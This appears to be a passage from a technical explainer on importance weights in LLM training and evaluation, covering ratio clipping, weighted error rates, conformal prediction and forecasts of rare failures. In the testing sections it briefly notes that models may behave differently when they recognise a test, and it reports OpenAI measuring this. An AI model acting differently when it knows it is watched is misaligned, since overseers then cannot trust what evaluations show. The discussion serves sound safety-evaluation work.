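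Using a clipped ratio as a weight adds the same kind of bias as any other cap. If a token had a probability of 1% when the old policy produced it and has 3% now, its ratio is 3. Clipping the ratio to 1.2 treats the token as if its new probability were 1.2%. Clipping can happen even before any learning, because the software that generates responses can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. If the difference is large enough, the token's ratio falls outside the clipping range.

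*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that a single clipping range typically clips unlikely tokens too often, because the variance of the ratio depends strongly on the token's probability. The update can then point in a substantially different direction even if its size is unchanged. *EPIC* (2026) describes the general trade-off as accepting controlled bias in return for lower variance and more stable training.

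Another method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response. This equals the full weight raised to the power 1/T, so it is an extreme case of the flattening described earlier. In the 10,000-token example, the logarithm of the full product has a standard deviation of about 3.2, while the logarithm of the geometric mean has a standard deviation of 0.0003. Almost every response therefore has a geometric mean between 0.998 and 1.001. A weight this close to 1 hardly corrects the shift, and its main use is to show when the policy has moved too far.

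The clipping range has to match the kind of ratio. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, puts GSPO's published range at about 0.0001, roughly a thousand times tighter than the usual range for token ratios. Using the wider range with GSPO's averaged ratio clips almost nothing, and training can become unstable. Using it with the unaveraged product clips nearly 100% of responses, so the update vanishes. This is consistent with the 10,000-token example, where about 98% of the products would fall outside 0.8 to 1.2 if their logarithms were normally distributed.

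Recent proposals vary the range with a token's position t. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ratios up to position t and widens the range in proportion to √t. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the geometric mean of those ratios and narrows the range in proportion to 1/√t. Both rules follow from treating the logarithms of the token ratios as independent, because the spread of their sum then grows like √t and the spread of their average shrinks like 1/√t.

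### Estimating a deployed system's error rate

Weights are simpler to use in testing than in training. The system is fixed before the test begins, so if the weights are exact and the test distribution fully covers the deployment distribution, the system's weighted error rate on labelled test inputs is an unbiased estimate of its error rate in deployment.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions and knows from usage logs how common each topic is in deployment:

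| Topic | Test questions | Share of deployment | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 500 | 20% | 0.4 | 2% |
| General | 450 | 50% | 1.11 | 4% |
| Medical | 50 | 30% | 6 | 20% |

The unweighted error rate is 3.8% and the weighted one is 8.4%. With the number of questions on each topic fixed, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the 50 medical questions account for 93% of the variance. Adding 100 medical questions would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points, while adding 1,000 questions in the original proportions would reduce it only to 1.2. A developer who can choose the test questions should therefore collect more questions on the topics with large weights.

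These weights correct only for differences in topic. If the medical questions in the test are easier than the ones users ask, the estimate will still be too low. The same problem arises if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because test questions may have features that deployment questions lack.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each input instead of a single prediction, and aims for the set to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, credits Tibshirani and colleagues with extending the method to covariate shift in 2019. The extended method works as follows:

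1. Set aside m labelled source examples that played no part in training. Give each a score that is high when the model fits its label badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
2. Give each score the weight w(x) of its input. Add the weight of the new input at a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown.
3. Find the lowest threshold with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it.
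4. Include every label whose score for the new input is no higher than the threshold.

If the new input has more than 10% of the total weight, no finite threshold covers 90% of the weight, so the prediction set contains every possible label. With 1,000 examples whose weights sum to 1,000, this happens when the new input's weight is above about 111.

In the earlier example of a rare region with weight 5,000, a typical sample of 10,000 has no examples from the region, and its weights sum to about 9,500. A new input from the region then has 34% of the total weight, so its prediction set contains every label. That set is not a useful prediction, but it shows that data is lacking, which the sample's ESS does not. This warning depends on an accurate weight. If a classifier estimated the weight at 50, the set would look normal.

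The weight at infinity also matters in small samples without any shift. In Pournaderi's example of ten equally weighted scores, leaving it out reduces coverage from the intended 90% to 9/11, or 82%.

The 90% guarantee holds on average over all the samples that could have been set aside. The developer has only one sample, and the coverage of the resulting threshold varies from sample to sample. Pournaderi proves that this variation shrinks like 1/√m if and only if d2 is finite, with no condition on the largest weight. If F is the intended coverage and, over the target distribution, the weights are uncorrelated with whether the set contains the true label, the variance of the coverage is about d2 · F · (1 − F)/m. With m = 1,000 and F = 90%, the standard deviation of the coverage is 0.9 percentage points without a shift and 1.6 with the easy/hard shift, where d2 is 2.78.

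When d2 is infinite, the coverage converges more slowly. If the probability of a weight above t falls like t^(−p), with p between 1 and 2, and the scores are unrelated to the weights far out in the tail, the error shrinks roughly like m^(−(1 − 1/p)). For p = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when d2 is finite. The usual error margins based on a normal distribution are also invalid when d2 is infinite.

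Pournaderi also covers estimated weights. If the estimate uses the inputs of the examples set aside, the coverage can vary less than with the true weights, as the estimated risk did in the easy/hard example. To measure this variation by resampling the data, the developer has to re-estimate the weights in every resample, because keeping them fixed gives the wrong answer.

### Forecasting failures before release

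Some failures of language models are so rare that a test set of ordinary size contains none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures by measuring the probability that each test query produces a harmful response, even if no sampled response is harmful. The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
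2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

One method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

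This method needs far fewer queries than waiting for a failure because it assumes a shape for the tail. It also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can reduce any mismatch between the two but can't account for changes over time.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the mismatch by testing on inputs close to the target. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how developers take de-identified conversations from an earlier deployment, replace the next response with one from the new model, and check it for misbehaviour. On measures of whether the new model thought it was being tested, its behaviour in these simulations was close to its behaviour in real use, unlike its behaviour in traditional evaluations.

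*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at usage data. The paper reports that, for types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a test made of difficult prompts.

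The simulation needs no density ratio, but its estimates of rare behaviours are still imprecise. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would occur about 13 times in 1.3 million conversations, so random variation alone would give the estimate a relative standard error of 28%. The earlier conversations may also not represent new kinds of use that a more capable model attracts.

Outside researchers usually have no access to such logs, so OpenAI also measured misbehaviour rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared them with the rates in real use. In 95% of the comparisons, the two rates were within a factor of 11 of each other. A forecast of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 9,000.
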